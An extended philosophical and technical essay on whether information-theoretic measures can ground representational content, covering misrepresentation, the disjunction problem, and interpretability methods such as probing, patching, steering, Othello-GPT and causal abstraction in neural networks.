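Smoke carries information about fire without representing it. Artiga and Sebastián argue that such cases show a gap in any theory of content built only from information. Representations presumably aren't everywhere, but information is, because anything in a causal chain carries information about its possible causes and effects.

A theory of content has to explain why a state represents a vertical line rather than, say, a circle, and why it represents anything at all. Comparing amounts of information might answer the first question, provided that we already know the state is a representation. It cannot answer the second, because smoke may well depend on fire more than on anything else, yet smoke does not represent fire.

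### Error and the disjunction problem

A state with content can be wrong, and *Information and Content* requires any theory of content to allow for this. Even a strong correlation is not enough to give a state content, because correlations are not true or false.

The difficulty is most serious for Dretske's strict notion of information. On this notion, a state R carries the information that S if, given certain background conditions, P(S|R) = 1, while P(S) is less than 1 without R. Dretske tried to allow for error by distinguishing a learning period, in which the state acquires its content and cannot misrepresent, from the period afterwards. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that this fails, partly because the same difficulties arise within the learning period.

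A less demanding theory says that the content of a state is whatever reliably causes it. The mouse's "north" state should count as mistaken when an experimenter has sprayed only cheese scent in the north. But the spray causes the state just as reliably as cheese does, so the theory gives the state the content "cheese or spray to the north", which is true on the sprayed trial. Any other cause of apparent error would be added to the content in the same way, so the state would never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B".

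The same problem arises for truth probes. A state that occurs with both true sentences and plausible false ones could represent them as true and sometimes be wrong, or represent them as plausible and always be right.

Some philosophers think the problem of error is exaggerated. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, rightly note that error is possible if a belief's content is whatever it correlates with positively. On the draughty floor, the mouse's "north" state raises the probability that the cheese is north from 0.25 to 0.9, so a state with that content would be false a tenth of the time. But the state also raises the probability that the cheese is north or south from 0.5 to 1, and a state with that content would never be false. Positive correlation therefore permits error but does not determine which content the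 state has. To choose between "X" and "X or Y", Sober and colleagues look for circumstances in which natural selection would favour a belief with the content "X", which means relying on something besides the correlation.

### Choosing the strongest dependence

A more ambitious approach is to compare correlations and choose the strongest. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, whatever actually caused it on the occasion. He uses the mutual information between one state and one object, log₂(P(R|S)/P(R)), whose average over all pairs is the ordinary measure. Artiga and Sebastián turn his proposal into two conditions. A state Rᵢ represents Sᵢ if, for every other object Sⱼ and every other state Rⱼ:

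1. P(Rᵢ|Sᵢ) > P(Rᵢ|Sⱼ)
2. P(Sᵢ|Rᵢ) > P(Sᵢ|Rⱼ)

The first condition requires that, among objects, Sᵢ most reliably produces the state Rᵢ. The second requires that, among states, Rᵢ most strongly indicates the object Sᵢ. Artiga and Sebastián illustrate this with a group of neurons that responds to dogs and sometimes to wolves or fat cats, and another group that responds to all mammals. Dogs trigger the first group more reliably than wolves do, so by the first condition that group represents dogs, and it is wrong when a wolf triggers it. The mammal group also responds to dogs, but it is a weaker sign of a dog than the first group is, so by the second condition it does not represent dogs.

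This answers the disjunction problem. On the draughty floor, the "north" state occurs on 0.9 of the trials with cheese in the north and on 0.1 of those with cheese in the south. For "north or south", the figure is the average of the two, 0.5. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so a disjunction can at most match the figure for its best part.

Eliasmith, a theorist of neural coding, had a similar idea, which he calls the statistical dependence hypothesis (Eliasmith 2005). He held that a neural state refers to the causally related events on which it has the highest statistical dependence under all stimulus conditions. On his full view, content also depends partly on use, because it depends on the decoders that determine what later stages do with the neural code.

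In *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, Weissglass (2020) also tries to use information theory to solve the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher later argued that a theory based on statistical relations and success at categorisation handles misrepresentation better than one based on functions.

### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián test the two conditions on a case of mimicry. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators leave it alone. Suppose that bees and droneflies each trigger the predator's avoidance state in 60% of encounters, and that 40% of the insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. When the state occurs, the insect is a dronefly 60% of the time. It still seems that the state represents bees, or something dangerous, because otherwise we could not explain why the predator leaves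 good food alone. But bees do not trigger the state more reliably than droneflies, so condition 1 fails. If bees evolve to look less like typical bees, which could benefit them once mimics are common, droneflies will trigger the state more reliably than bees.

This is a good counterexample, but it proves less than it might seem to. If bees triggered the state on 61% of encounters and droneflies on 60%, condition 1 would select bees, even though the predator would be wrong most of the time. So the condition allows frequent error, but not an impostor that triggers the state as reliably as the real thing.

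Artiga and Sebastián also complain that, on such a theory, killing some bees could change what a state means. This does not apply to condition 1, because the chance that a bee triggers the state does not depend on how many bees there are. The complaint has more force against condition 2. Suppose 90% of bees and 50% of droneflies trigger state A, while 50% of bees and 50% of wasps trigger state B. With equal numbers of each insect, a bee is present 64% of the time when A occurs and 50% of the time when B occurs. If the number of droneflies triples and the predator stays the same, the figure for A falls to 37.5%, below the figure for B, so A no longer satisfies condition 2 for bees.

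The conditions also have trouble when two states represent the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián consider one state in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex that both represent the path of the same moving object. If one is a slightly better sign of the path than the other, condition 2 implies that only the better one represents it. This would be a problem for neural networks, in which several layers often carry almost the same information. Allowing ties and near-ties would let both states count. But if condition 1 made a similar allowance, the state of a predator that confuses bees with droneflies would count as ambiguous, when the predator may just be making a mistake.

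### Causes closer to the state

Condition 1 again selects the scent over the cheese, because the "north" state occurs on every trial when the scent comes from the north but on only 90% of trials when the cheese is there. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a brain region that responds to faces. Its activity probably depends even more on earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, than on faces, so the theory would imply that the region represents the thalamus.

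Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, argue that this makes it impossible to distinguish a representation of a stimulus from a representation of another representation. People have both kinds, since someone can see a red ball and also believe that she is seeing one. In their example, the visual system combines separate representations of redness and motion into a representation of a red moving object. The motion representation is closer to this final state than the object is, so they expect the final state to depend on the motion representation at least as strongly as on the object. The theory would then treat a representation of an object as a representation of a representation.

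In a comment published with Sebastián and Artiga's paper, Dan Ryder shows that the example does not work as it stands. If most moving things are not red, the motion representation usually occurs without the final state, so P(final state|motion representation) is low. He also repairs the example by treating the representations of redness and motion as a pair. The pair produces the final state more reliably than the object does, since the visual system sometimes fails to register the object.

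Rosa Cao, in the other comment, defends the statistical theories by appealing to perceptual invariance. The same object causes different early activity in different light and from different angles, yet leads to the same high-level state. So perhaps no single early pattern is as closely tied to that state as the object is. This is a good reply if each candidate for what the state is about has to be a single pattern. It fails if a candidate can be "any of the early patterns that lead to this state", because in a deterministic network that candidate produces the state with probability 1.

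The same problem can arise in a language model. Suppose a state predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. The state might represent the model's own uncertainty or the difficulty of the question. The model tends to be uncertain about hard questions, so a strong correlation with either gives little reason to prefer one description over the other.

### Who chooses the candidates

Cao also objects to how Sebastián and Artiga present Usher. She says he offered the two conditions as separate schemes for two kinds of content and never required a state to meet both. He also applied them to a set of external objects he had fixed in advance, so earlier brain states were not candidates under the scheme that compares objects.

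That is a fair defence of Usher, but it means that the result depends heavily on which candidates are allowed. Ryder points out that a visual representation of squares correlates better with squares in good light than with squares in general. For the same reason, "cheese to the north and no draught" scores higher than "cheese to the north", at 1 against 0.9. The averaging that eliminated broad disjunctions now favours narrow conditions that nobody would accept as the content. Usher excludes them by allowing only objects as candidates, not objects in a particular situation. Ryder replies that this restriction is arbitrary, because we need the theory to explain why the mouse represents cheese and not cheese without a draught.

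Eliasmith uses a different restriction. He agrees that a state probably depends most strongly on another neural state, so he holds that a state cannot represent anything that belongs to the system's own computations. Sebastián and Artiga raise two objections. First, many people think computations operate on representations, so we would need to know what the representations are before we could apply the restriction. Second, the restriction would rule out by definition any state that represents another state in the same computation, but whether such states exist is a question for research.

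### Skyrms's list of probability changes

The philosopher Brian Skyrms avoids having to choose a single winner. For him, the informational content of a signal is a list of how much the signal changes the probability of each possible state of the world. If there are four possible states, the list is:

⟨log₂(P(S₁|R)/P(S₁)), …, log₂(P(S₄|R)/P(S₄))⟩

On the draughty floor, the mouse's "north" state has the list ⟨1.85, −∞, −1.32, −∞⟩ for north, east, south and west. This means the cheese is more likely than before to be north, less likely to be south, and certainly not east or west. Cao sees an advantage in this approach because a signal can carry information about both an external object and another internal state, and we don't have to pick only one as the content. Sebastián and Artiga reply that Skyrms gives no criterion for which states belong on the list.

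The list describes what someone could learn from the signal in more detail than a single number of bits does, but error is still a problem. The only definite claims on the list are the entries of −∞, which exclude a position altogether. If the cheese is ever south while the "north" state occurs, then P(south|state) is above 0 and the entry for south is not −∞. The list therefore doesn't exclude south, so it is not false when the draught misleads the mouse and the cheese is there. In the unchanging world, every signal leaves the probability of "north" at 1, so the entry for "north" is log₂ 1, or 0.

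Isaac (2018) also bases content on patterns of correlation. Information theory assumes ergodicity, roughly that a long enough run of events has the same statistics as the whole process. Isaac's new proposal is that violations of this assumption could help to explain misrepresentation. For instance, if a signal's content came from statistics that no longer hold, the signal could be wrong about the present. Anyone defending such a theory would need to specify which stretch of the past fixes the content.

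### maxMI

In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) proposes that the content of a representation is the item with which it shares the most mutual information, out of a set of candidates restricted in a principled way. He calls this thesis maxMI and presents it as the theory that parts of neuroscience already rely on without stating it. In a simplified example, a neuron helps a person recognise faces, and the candidates are the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears and the width of the mouth. Under maxMI, the neuron represents whichever of these it shares the most information with.

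There are three restrictions. First, later parts of the system must be able to use the state's possible values, so a difference in activation that nothing responds to doesn't count. Second, the senses must be able to tell the external item's values apart. Third, the function of the subsystem that contains the state must narrow down the set of items. Without this last restriction, lines, colours and shapes could be combined into endlessly many candidates, and it would make no sense to ask which had the most information.

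Heemskerk follows the philosopher Robert Cummins in defining a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the whole system. Function in this sense does not depend on the part's history, unlike the functions in many other theories of content. One part can have several functions. A pigeon's wings, for example, might serve both to fly and to keep eggs warm. Some cells in the visual cortex similarly help to detect both contrast and the orientation of lines, and Heemskerk accepts that they may have both contents. He allows for misrepresentation by arguing that a part can keep its function even when it fails to make its usual contribution.

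This is more plausible than choosing the strongest dependence in the world, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from mutual information. If scent and cheese are both candidates for the mouse, the scent has the higher mutual information with the state, at 2 bits to the cheese's 1.53. Adding detail to a candidate also never lowers its mutual information with the state, so "the position of the cheese together with the presence of a draught" has 2 bits as well, because the two together determine the scent. The answer is "cheese" only if the function excludes both rivals before anyone measures mutual information. Heemskerk would reply that an explanation of how the mouse finds cheese is about cheese, and that if the explanation is correct, the system does use information about cheese. That may be so, but then the function, rather than mutual information, selects the cheese over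 the scent.

Artiga and Sebastián predicted this difficulty for mixed theories. They suspect that once a notion of function is precise enough to select the right content, a high statistical dependence may no longer play an important role. Cao argues that if functions can explain content without information, so much the better, and that scientists can still use correlations as evidence about functions, which are harder to observe. Someone who studies a trained network can sensibly use measurements to find states that might be about the cheese, but needs other evidence to decide whether a state is about the cheese, the scent or the sensor activity.

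### What communication theory adds

There is a good case that Shannon's theory has some bearing on content, though many philosophers have concluded that it has none. Shannon set aside "these semantic aspects", the meanings that messages often already have. Weaver misquoted him as writing "the semantic aspects", and later philosophers repeated the broader version, but Shannon was talking about messages at the source. An engineer who ignores what a telegram means to its recipient must still take into account which letter each pattern of dots and dashes stands for, and Shannon described letters as "represented by" such patterns.

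If a sender transmits the results of coin tosses using 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the signal 101 represents heads, tails, heads, and this explains how the receiver reproduces the right sequence. If the receiver has the code reversed, it outputs tails, heads, tails. Mutual information is still 1 bit per toss, but every result is wrong. The case is like that of the clockwise mouse, except that communication theory has a second measure, the probability of error, which rises from 0 to 1 when the code is reversed.

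The defence accepts that mutual information cannot distinguish signals from cues. In biology, a signal evolved to inform a receiver, such as the dance by which a honeybee tells other bees where food is. A cue is something a receiver uses that did not evolve to inform it, such as the position of the sun. But this limitation does not extend to all of communication theory, because some of its theorems apply only where a sender can adapt the signal to a receiver. One concerns how accurately a receiver can reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, which depends on the sender's choice of code. Another gives the lowest transmission rate that allows a required accuracy, such as four correct results out of five. Kelly's theorem, which limits how much a receiver can gain from a given amount of mutual information, also applies to cues.

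This argument establishes that Shannon's remark does not show that signals lack content, and that the weakness of correlation measures does not mean communication theory as a whole cannot account for content. Once we know the source, the code and what counts as success, we can say what each signal represents and when the receiver gets it wrong. But the argument relies heavily on the idea of function. Its defender concedes that turning one set of symbols into another does not give the new symbols any content. They acquire content because the sender and receiver have a joint function, which for a telegraph comes from the engineers who designed both ends.

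Nobody wrote down a code for the mouse's network. To apply the argument there, a researcher would have to identify a part of the network that works as a receiver and define success for it. Spare units with no outgoing connections have no receiver, so the argument gives no reason to think they represent anything.

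## Checking that the output depends on the information

A researcher should find out whether anything in the network responds to a state before asking what the state is about. Testing claim 2, that the output depends causally on the state, requires an intervention, as two very small networks show.

### Two small networks

The first network has two units, a and b, each with the value 0 or 1. In the data they always agree, and each value occurs half the time. The output copies a and has no connection to b. Anyone who sees b can still work out the output, so I(b; output) is 1 bit, the same as I(a; output). But if a researcher changes b, the output stays the same.

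In the second network, a and b are independent fair coin tosses. The output is a XOR b, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Whatever the value of a, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(a; output) is 0. But changing a while keeping b fixed always flips the output.

Conditional mutual information solves the problem in the XOR network. Once b is known, a determines the output, so I(a; output | b) is 1 bit. Conditioning doesn't help with the copying network, where a and b always agree. There, I(a; output | b) and I(b; output | a) are both 0, and the researcher can't tell from the recordings which unit drives the output. To find out, they have to create a trial in which a and b differ, because the recordings contain none.

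### Removing, patching and steering

One way to intervene is to remove a property that a probe has decoded. A linear probe for a yes/no property picks out a direction w in the space of activations, and the researcher subtracts the part of the state h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1

Suppose the units of the copying network take the values −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. A probe that puts all its weight on b predicts their shared value perfectly. Removing the probe's direction sets b to 0 but leaves a unchanged, so the output doesn't change. A researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the shared value. A second probe would find the value in a, and removing that direction too would destroy the output. Ravfogel and colleagues' iterative null-space projection, one of the methods Harding discusses, repeats these steps until linear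 probes can no longer predict the value.

Removing many directions from a state can damage it even if the property is irrelevant to the task. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared their removals with projections into a random subspace of the same size. Only damage beyond what the random projection causes is evidence about the property.

Patching replaces a state with one recorded while the network was processing a different input. If both units of the copying network are 0, patching in b = 1 from another run leaves the output at 0, while patching in a = 1 changes it to 1. In a language model, researchers usually patch many units at once, so the two inputs should differ only in the property of interest. Harding notes that such pairs are available for simple cases, such as the gender of a pronoun, but are hard to build in general. Patching also assumes that the network represents the second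 input correctly, which is risky when a researcher is trying to explain the network's mistakes.

In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the state to push it towards some property. Yetman describes a similar 2024 experiment by Templeton and colleagues on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into distinct and ideally interpretable patterns. One pattern corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it previously would not have, and even identified itself as the bridge. When they held a pattern for brain sciences high, the model named neuroscience instead of physics as the most interesting science.

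These results show that the patterns can influence the output. They are weaker evidence about what the patterns do at normal strength, because a large intervention may produce a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Harding warns that such states can cause strange behaviour, and that the effect grows with the number of layers after the intervention.

A change that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Suppose the copying network outputs 1 whenever either unit is 1. When both are 1, setting one to 0 doesn't change the output, even though either unit alone is enough to produce it. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same time. A researcher can't rerun the fire without the lightning, but can rerun a network on the same input, changing each unit separately and then both together.

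### Measuring causal influence in bits

Mutual information can itself measure influence if the researcher, and not the data, decides the value of the cause. Suppose a researcher sets a by tossing a coin, ignoring the value the network would have given it, and records the output. Write p(o|do(a)) for the probability of output o when the researcher sets a, and p*(o) for its average over the values set. The information flow from a to the output is:

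Σ p(a) Σ p(o|do(a)) log₂(p(o|do(a)) / p*(o))

This is the ordinary formula for mutual information, with the effects of interventions in place of observed frequencies. In the copying network, it correctly gives 1 bit for a and 0 for b. In the XOR network, it still gives 0 for a if b continues to vary, because the output is 1 half the time whichever value the researcher gives a. If the researcher also holds b fixed, the flow from a is 1 bit. Researchers who report information flow therefore have to state what they held fixed.

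Causal specificity applies the same calculation to how finely a cause controls its effect. It can distinguish a cause that works like a dial from one that works like an on/off switch. Suppose the cheese is in the north, and a researcher randomly switches on or off the units that keep the mouse's whole network active. The mouse goes north or stands still, which gives 1 bit. If the researcher instead sets the direction state to one of its four patterns at random, the mouse goes in any of four directions, which gives 2 bits. But a cause with only two settings can never score above 1 bit, so a low score does not show that a state merely keeps the network running. A high score doesn't establish content either, because the clockwise mouse's state also controls the direction of movement perfectly and scores 2 bits.

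Transfer entropy looks similar but does not measure causal influence. It asks how much the present value of X helps to predict the next value of Y, for someone who already knows the present value of Y:

I(Y at t+1; X at t | Y at t)

More general versions include longer stretches of the past. Transfer entropy has a direction because X comes before Y. People can easily mistake this direction for a causal one, but every term comes from passive recordings. Suppose both small networks receive fresh values at each step and produce their output one step later. The transfer entropy from b to the copying network's output is then 1 bit, although b has no effect on that output. The transfer entropy from a to the XOR network's output is 0, although changing a always changes the output. Conditioning on the other unit solves the XOR case but gives 0 for both units of the copying network, as conditional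 mutual information did.

### The network that plays Othello

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers both decoded a state and intervened on it. In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. As Yetman recounts, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on millions of games, written as lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", with no rules or description of the board. At its best, the model continued games with legal moves 99.99% of the time. When trained on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games.

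This makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised games, but it does not show what the model did instead. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to work from anywhere nearby. Yetman concludes that no behaviour by itself proves that a representation is present.

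Li and colleagues found that only non-linear probes could decode from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues, also in 2023, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and then a linear probe worked. The earlier example of two units that agree or disagree helps to explain the difference. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so a linear probe cannot recover its colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours".

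Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the activations at each layer to flip a square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is strong evidence for claim 2. It also supports claim 3, because flipping one disc makes particular moves legal and others illegal, and random damage to the network is unlikely to reproduce that pattern.

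However, the model does not rely on the board state throughout a game. Nanda and colleagues found that, later in a game, the model often computed its next move before it had computed the board state. Yetman suggests that this is probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

It is also unclear whether the state is about a board. The list of moves determines the position, so a state about the board and a state that summarises the list would respond to these interventions in the same way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* uses Othello-GPT as an example of probing, and argues that if mental representation is just carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. The smoke example is a good reason to reject that view of representation. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

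### Harding's tests

Harding shows how to test each of her three criteria: information, use and misrepresentation. Her test for information is the probe bound described earlier. To test use, she needs to reduce the information in one activation on one occasion. Mutual information does not apply there, because a single fixed activation has no uncertainty. She therefore measures the uncertainty in a probe's output when it receives that activation. For a yes/no property, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits if the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, and one bit if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5.

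Harding's "ablate" intervention must make every successful probe for the property less certain, counting only probes that are plausible stand-ins for the later layers. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. If the output then gets worse, the network was using the information on that input.

Harding illustrates the need for the second condition with BERT. Suppose BERT fills a gap in a sentence about a man with some children, and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher who suspects that BERT uses information about whether each noun is singular or plural removes that information, and "waves" loses its advantage. But the change may also have scrambled the information about which noun goes with the verb, which could have the same effect. Running a probe for sentence structure before and after the change would show whether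 this happened.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects a state and checks whether the model's output improves. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because a state represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the state so that the probes' output shifts towards "noun", again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the error in the state helps explain BERT's mistake.

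No experiment can check every probe and every other property. Harding accepts this and treats representation as a matter of degree. She recommends controlling for many properties, since probes take little compute to train. She also accepts that when two properties are closely correlated, there may be no fact about which one a state represents.

A deeper problem is that Harding's probes learn from the true labels. A probe trained on the clockwise mouse with the misaligned nose would learn to assign the label "west" to the pattern that sends the mouse north, and the label would be right every time. The test would find nothing to correct, yet the mouse never gets any cheese. Her test can detect a state that departs from its usual correlation with a property, but not a state that is wrong every time.

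Yetman's main argument for dropping the third criterion is that a map's accuracy does not by itself explain whether its user arrives. Harding could reply that her criteria apply to one task at a time, so the map that is right only about Toronto's highways could represent the city for highway driving but misrepresent it for deliveries. Yetman objects that this loses too much generality, because having a map should help to explain someone's journeys between any two points in the city. This objection is a good reason to test a state on several tasks, but it leaves open whether the state can be wrong.

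Yetman also objects that knowledge is a representational state, yet nobody can know something false. This objection is weak because Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible in principle, and someone who knows that the cheese is north has a belief that would have been false if the cheese had been elsewhere.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer, while the methods so far test one state or property at a time. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, pairs each variable with part of the network, and checks whether swapping values has the same effect in the algorithm and the network.

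Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. For the input A, A, B, C, the first pair is equal and the second is not, so the answer is "no". In another input, D, E, F, F, the first pair is unequal. If that value replaces the first pair's value in the original input, both values are "unequal" and the algorithm answers "yes". If the network uses this algorithm, patching the corresponding part of its state from the second input into the first should also change its answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

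The relevant part of the state may not correspond to a distinct set of units. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, addresses this by training an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

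### When almost any algorithm fits

Without some restriction on the map, a perfect match means very little. Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for text. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some state. And the network must have enough parts, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.

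The proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself. Since the state identifies the input, the map can calculate any intermediate value the algorithm needs. It can then convert the swapped coordinates into a state that produces the right answer, because some state leads to each output. This is much like the old worry that a large probe learns the task by itself, except that here the answers come from the network's own output.

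Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. With linear maps, a small network trained on the four-item task matched the algorithm that checks both pairs much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the linear result is weak evidence about where the network keeps its intermediate results. Even a network with random weights matched the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps.

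They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this last result, because models with random weights can't do the task.

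One reply is to allow only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model trained, a linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's skill at the task, which began to appear around step 3,000, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start. The linear map therefore seems to reveal more about what the model has learnt, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalise this intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map itself may have learnt some of the task. There is also good evidence that networks encode some properties non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

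A better reply is to test the map on new material. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A map that had captured how the model handles givers and receivers should have worked for any names. Researchers can also look for a match in untrained networks, or use control tasks, which Arora and colleagues applied to causal abstraction in 2024.

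The objection is much weaker against the Othello experiment. The direction that flipped a disc was linear and came from a probe trained to predict the board, not to produce the right moves after an intervention. The change in the moves was therefore an independent test of the hypothesis.

### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the map does not always leave a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. These networks are so small that a computer can check every candidate explanation of a given kind without training a flexible map.

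They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour by themselves. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly, and the units of a single circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in several consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Each algorithm matched more than one place with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

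Two algorithms for XOR can give the same answer on every input and still use different intermediate variables. One could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another could check whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, then answer 1 if either is true. If both algorithms match the same network perfectly, the test cannot show which variables the network's internal states stand for. This casts doubt on claim 3 but not on claim 2, since changing the units still changes the output.

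Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and researchers can similarly choose the description of a network that best helps them predict or control it. This is a sensible answer to disagreements about the level of detail, but it is less convincing as a reply to Méloux and colleagues, who fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation before looking for conflicts.

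Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. Researchers could accept any explanation that supports prediction and control, adopt stricter criteria, or require several kinds of evidence to agree. The first response is enough for an engineer who wants to change what the network does, but not for someone who wants to report the network's reason for an output, because "at least one input is 1" and "a is 1 without b" would be different reasons.

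It is hard to know how serious this problem is for large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so two algorithms have few chances to make different predictions. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which could rule out many candidate algorithms, but it also has far more parts where a wrong algorithm could fit by chance.

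## Measuring the part of the information that matters to the system

The interventions described so far alter a state and check what the network does next. Kolchinsky and Wolpert look further ahead, at whether the system survives. They define semantic information as the syntactic information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. They intend the definition to cover any physical system, living or not.

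### The procedure

The researcher first divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, and chooses a time span τ and a probability distribution over the starting states of X and Y. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest time spans from about 100 milliseconds, roughly our fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

The researcher then needs a viability function V, a number for how far the system still exists at the end of the time span. They use the negative entropy of the system's states:

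V = −H(X at time τ)

The reason for this choice is that living things can be in very few of the states their matter could take. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium is alive. If the entropy is high, the probability is spread over so many arrangements that little of it can fall on the living ones. Low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, however, because the probability could be concentrated on states in which the system is dead. V could also stay high while the system turned into something else, such as a human into a rhinoceros, since both have low entropy. V could instead be defined as the probability that the system is in a specified set of viable states, but nobody can list those states for a bacterium.

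Next, the researcher breaks the correlation between system and environment at the start and leaves everything else alone. Full scrambling replaces the joint distribution p(x,y) with p(x)p(y), so that each system starts in a randomly chosen environment. The researcher runs both versions to time τ and compares them:

value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble to dust within a year, so the value for rocks is close to 0. It is also low for hurricanes over an hour, if they are swapped into other places with warm water and cool air. But a bird that remembers where it hid food would be more likely to starve in a random environment, so its information has a high value.

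Full scrambling does not show which part of the information made the difference. For that, the researcher sorts the environment's states into groups and removes the system's information about differences within a group. If φ(y) is the group that contains y, then

p_φ(x|y) = p(x|φ(y))

In other words, when the environment is in state y, the system receives a state that normally goes with some member of y's group. If each environment state has a group to itself, nothing changes. If they all share one group, the result is full scrambling. Among the groupings that leave V unchanged, the researcher looks for the one that preserves the least mutual information, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the optimal intervention. They then define:

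- amount of semantic information = I(X;Y) under the optimal intervention
- semantic efficiency = this amount / the original I(X;Y)
- semantic content of a state x = p(y|x) under the optimal intervention

### Food in two places and in five

Suppose food is in one of two places with equal probability, and a system starts with perfect information about which. It also has 1,000 bits of information about other things that don't affect its survival. The mutual information is 1,001 bits. The optimal intervention scrambles the 1,000 irrelevant bits, leaving 1 bit of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.001.

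In a more detailed simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle, at place 3, with exact information about where the food is. It moves towards the food, eats when it is within one place of it, and dies if it goes five steps without eating. The mutual information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it makes no difference which of the three it is. The optimal intervention therefore uses the groups {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2:

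2 × 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) = 1.37 bits

The efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6. The value of the information is much larger, at 22.1 bits. This is roughly the chance that an agent with a random target would starve, about 24%, multiplied by the 100 bits of entropy that the simulation assigns to being dead. The value therefore depends on how the researcher models death, while the 1.37 bits depend only on which differences between places affect survival.

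The ratio of the value to the mutual information, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the thermodynamic multiplier, is about 9.5. Acquiring a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which could instead have lowered the system's entropy by one bit. The multiplier therefore compares the benefit of the information with the minimum energy needed to acquire it.

They also have a version for information that a system picks up over time, like a bacterium that keeps sensing the direction of food. In this version, they scramble the flow of information from environment to system at every step, measured by transfer entropy. Transfer entropy alone doesn't measure causal influence, but here they change the flow and observe the effect on viability.

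### Negative value and more than one optimum

If the agent moves away from the food instead, the value of the information is −13.7 bits, because the agent would live longer with a random target. The amount of semantic information is still 1.37 bits and the efficiency about 0.6, because both measures include information that either raises or lowers viability.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative value as misrepresentation, which is doubtful because the fleeing agent has perfect information about the food and only its response is harmful. Like mutual information, the value is the same for a mouse with a misaligned nose and one with misaligned legs if both starve equally often.

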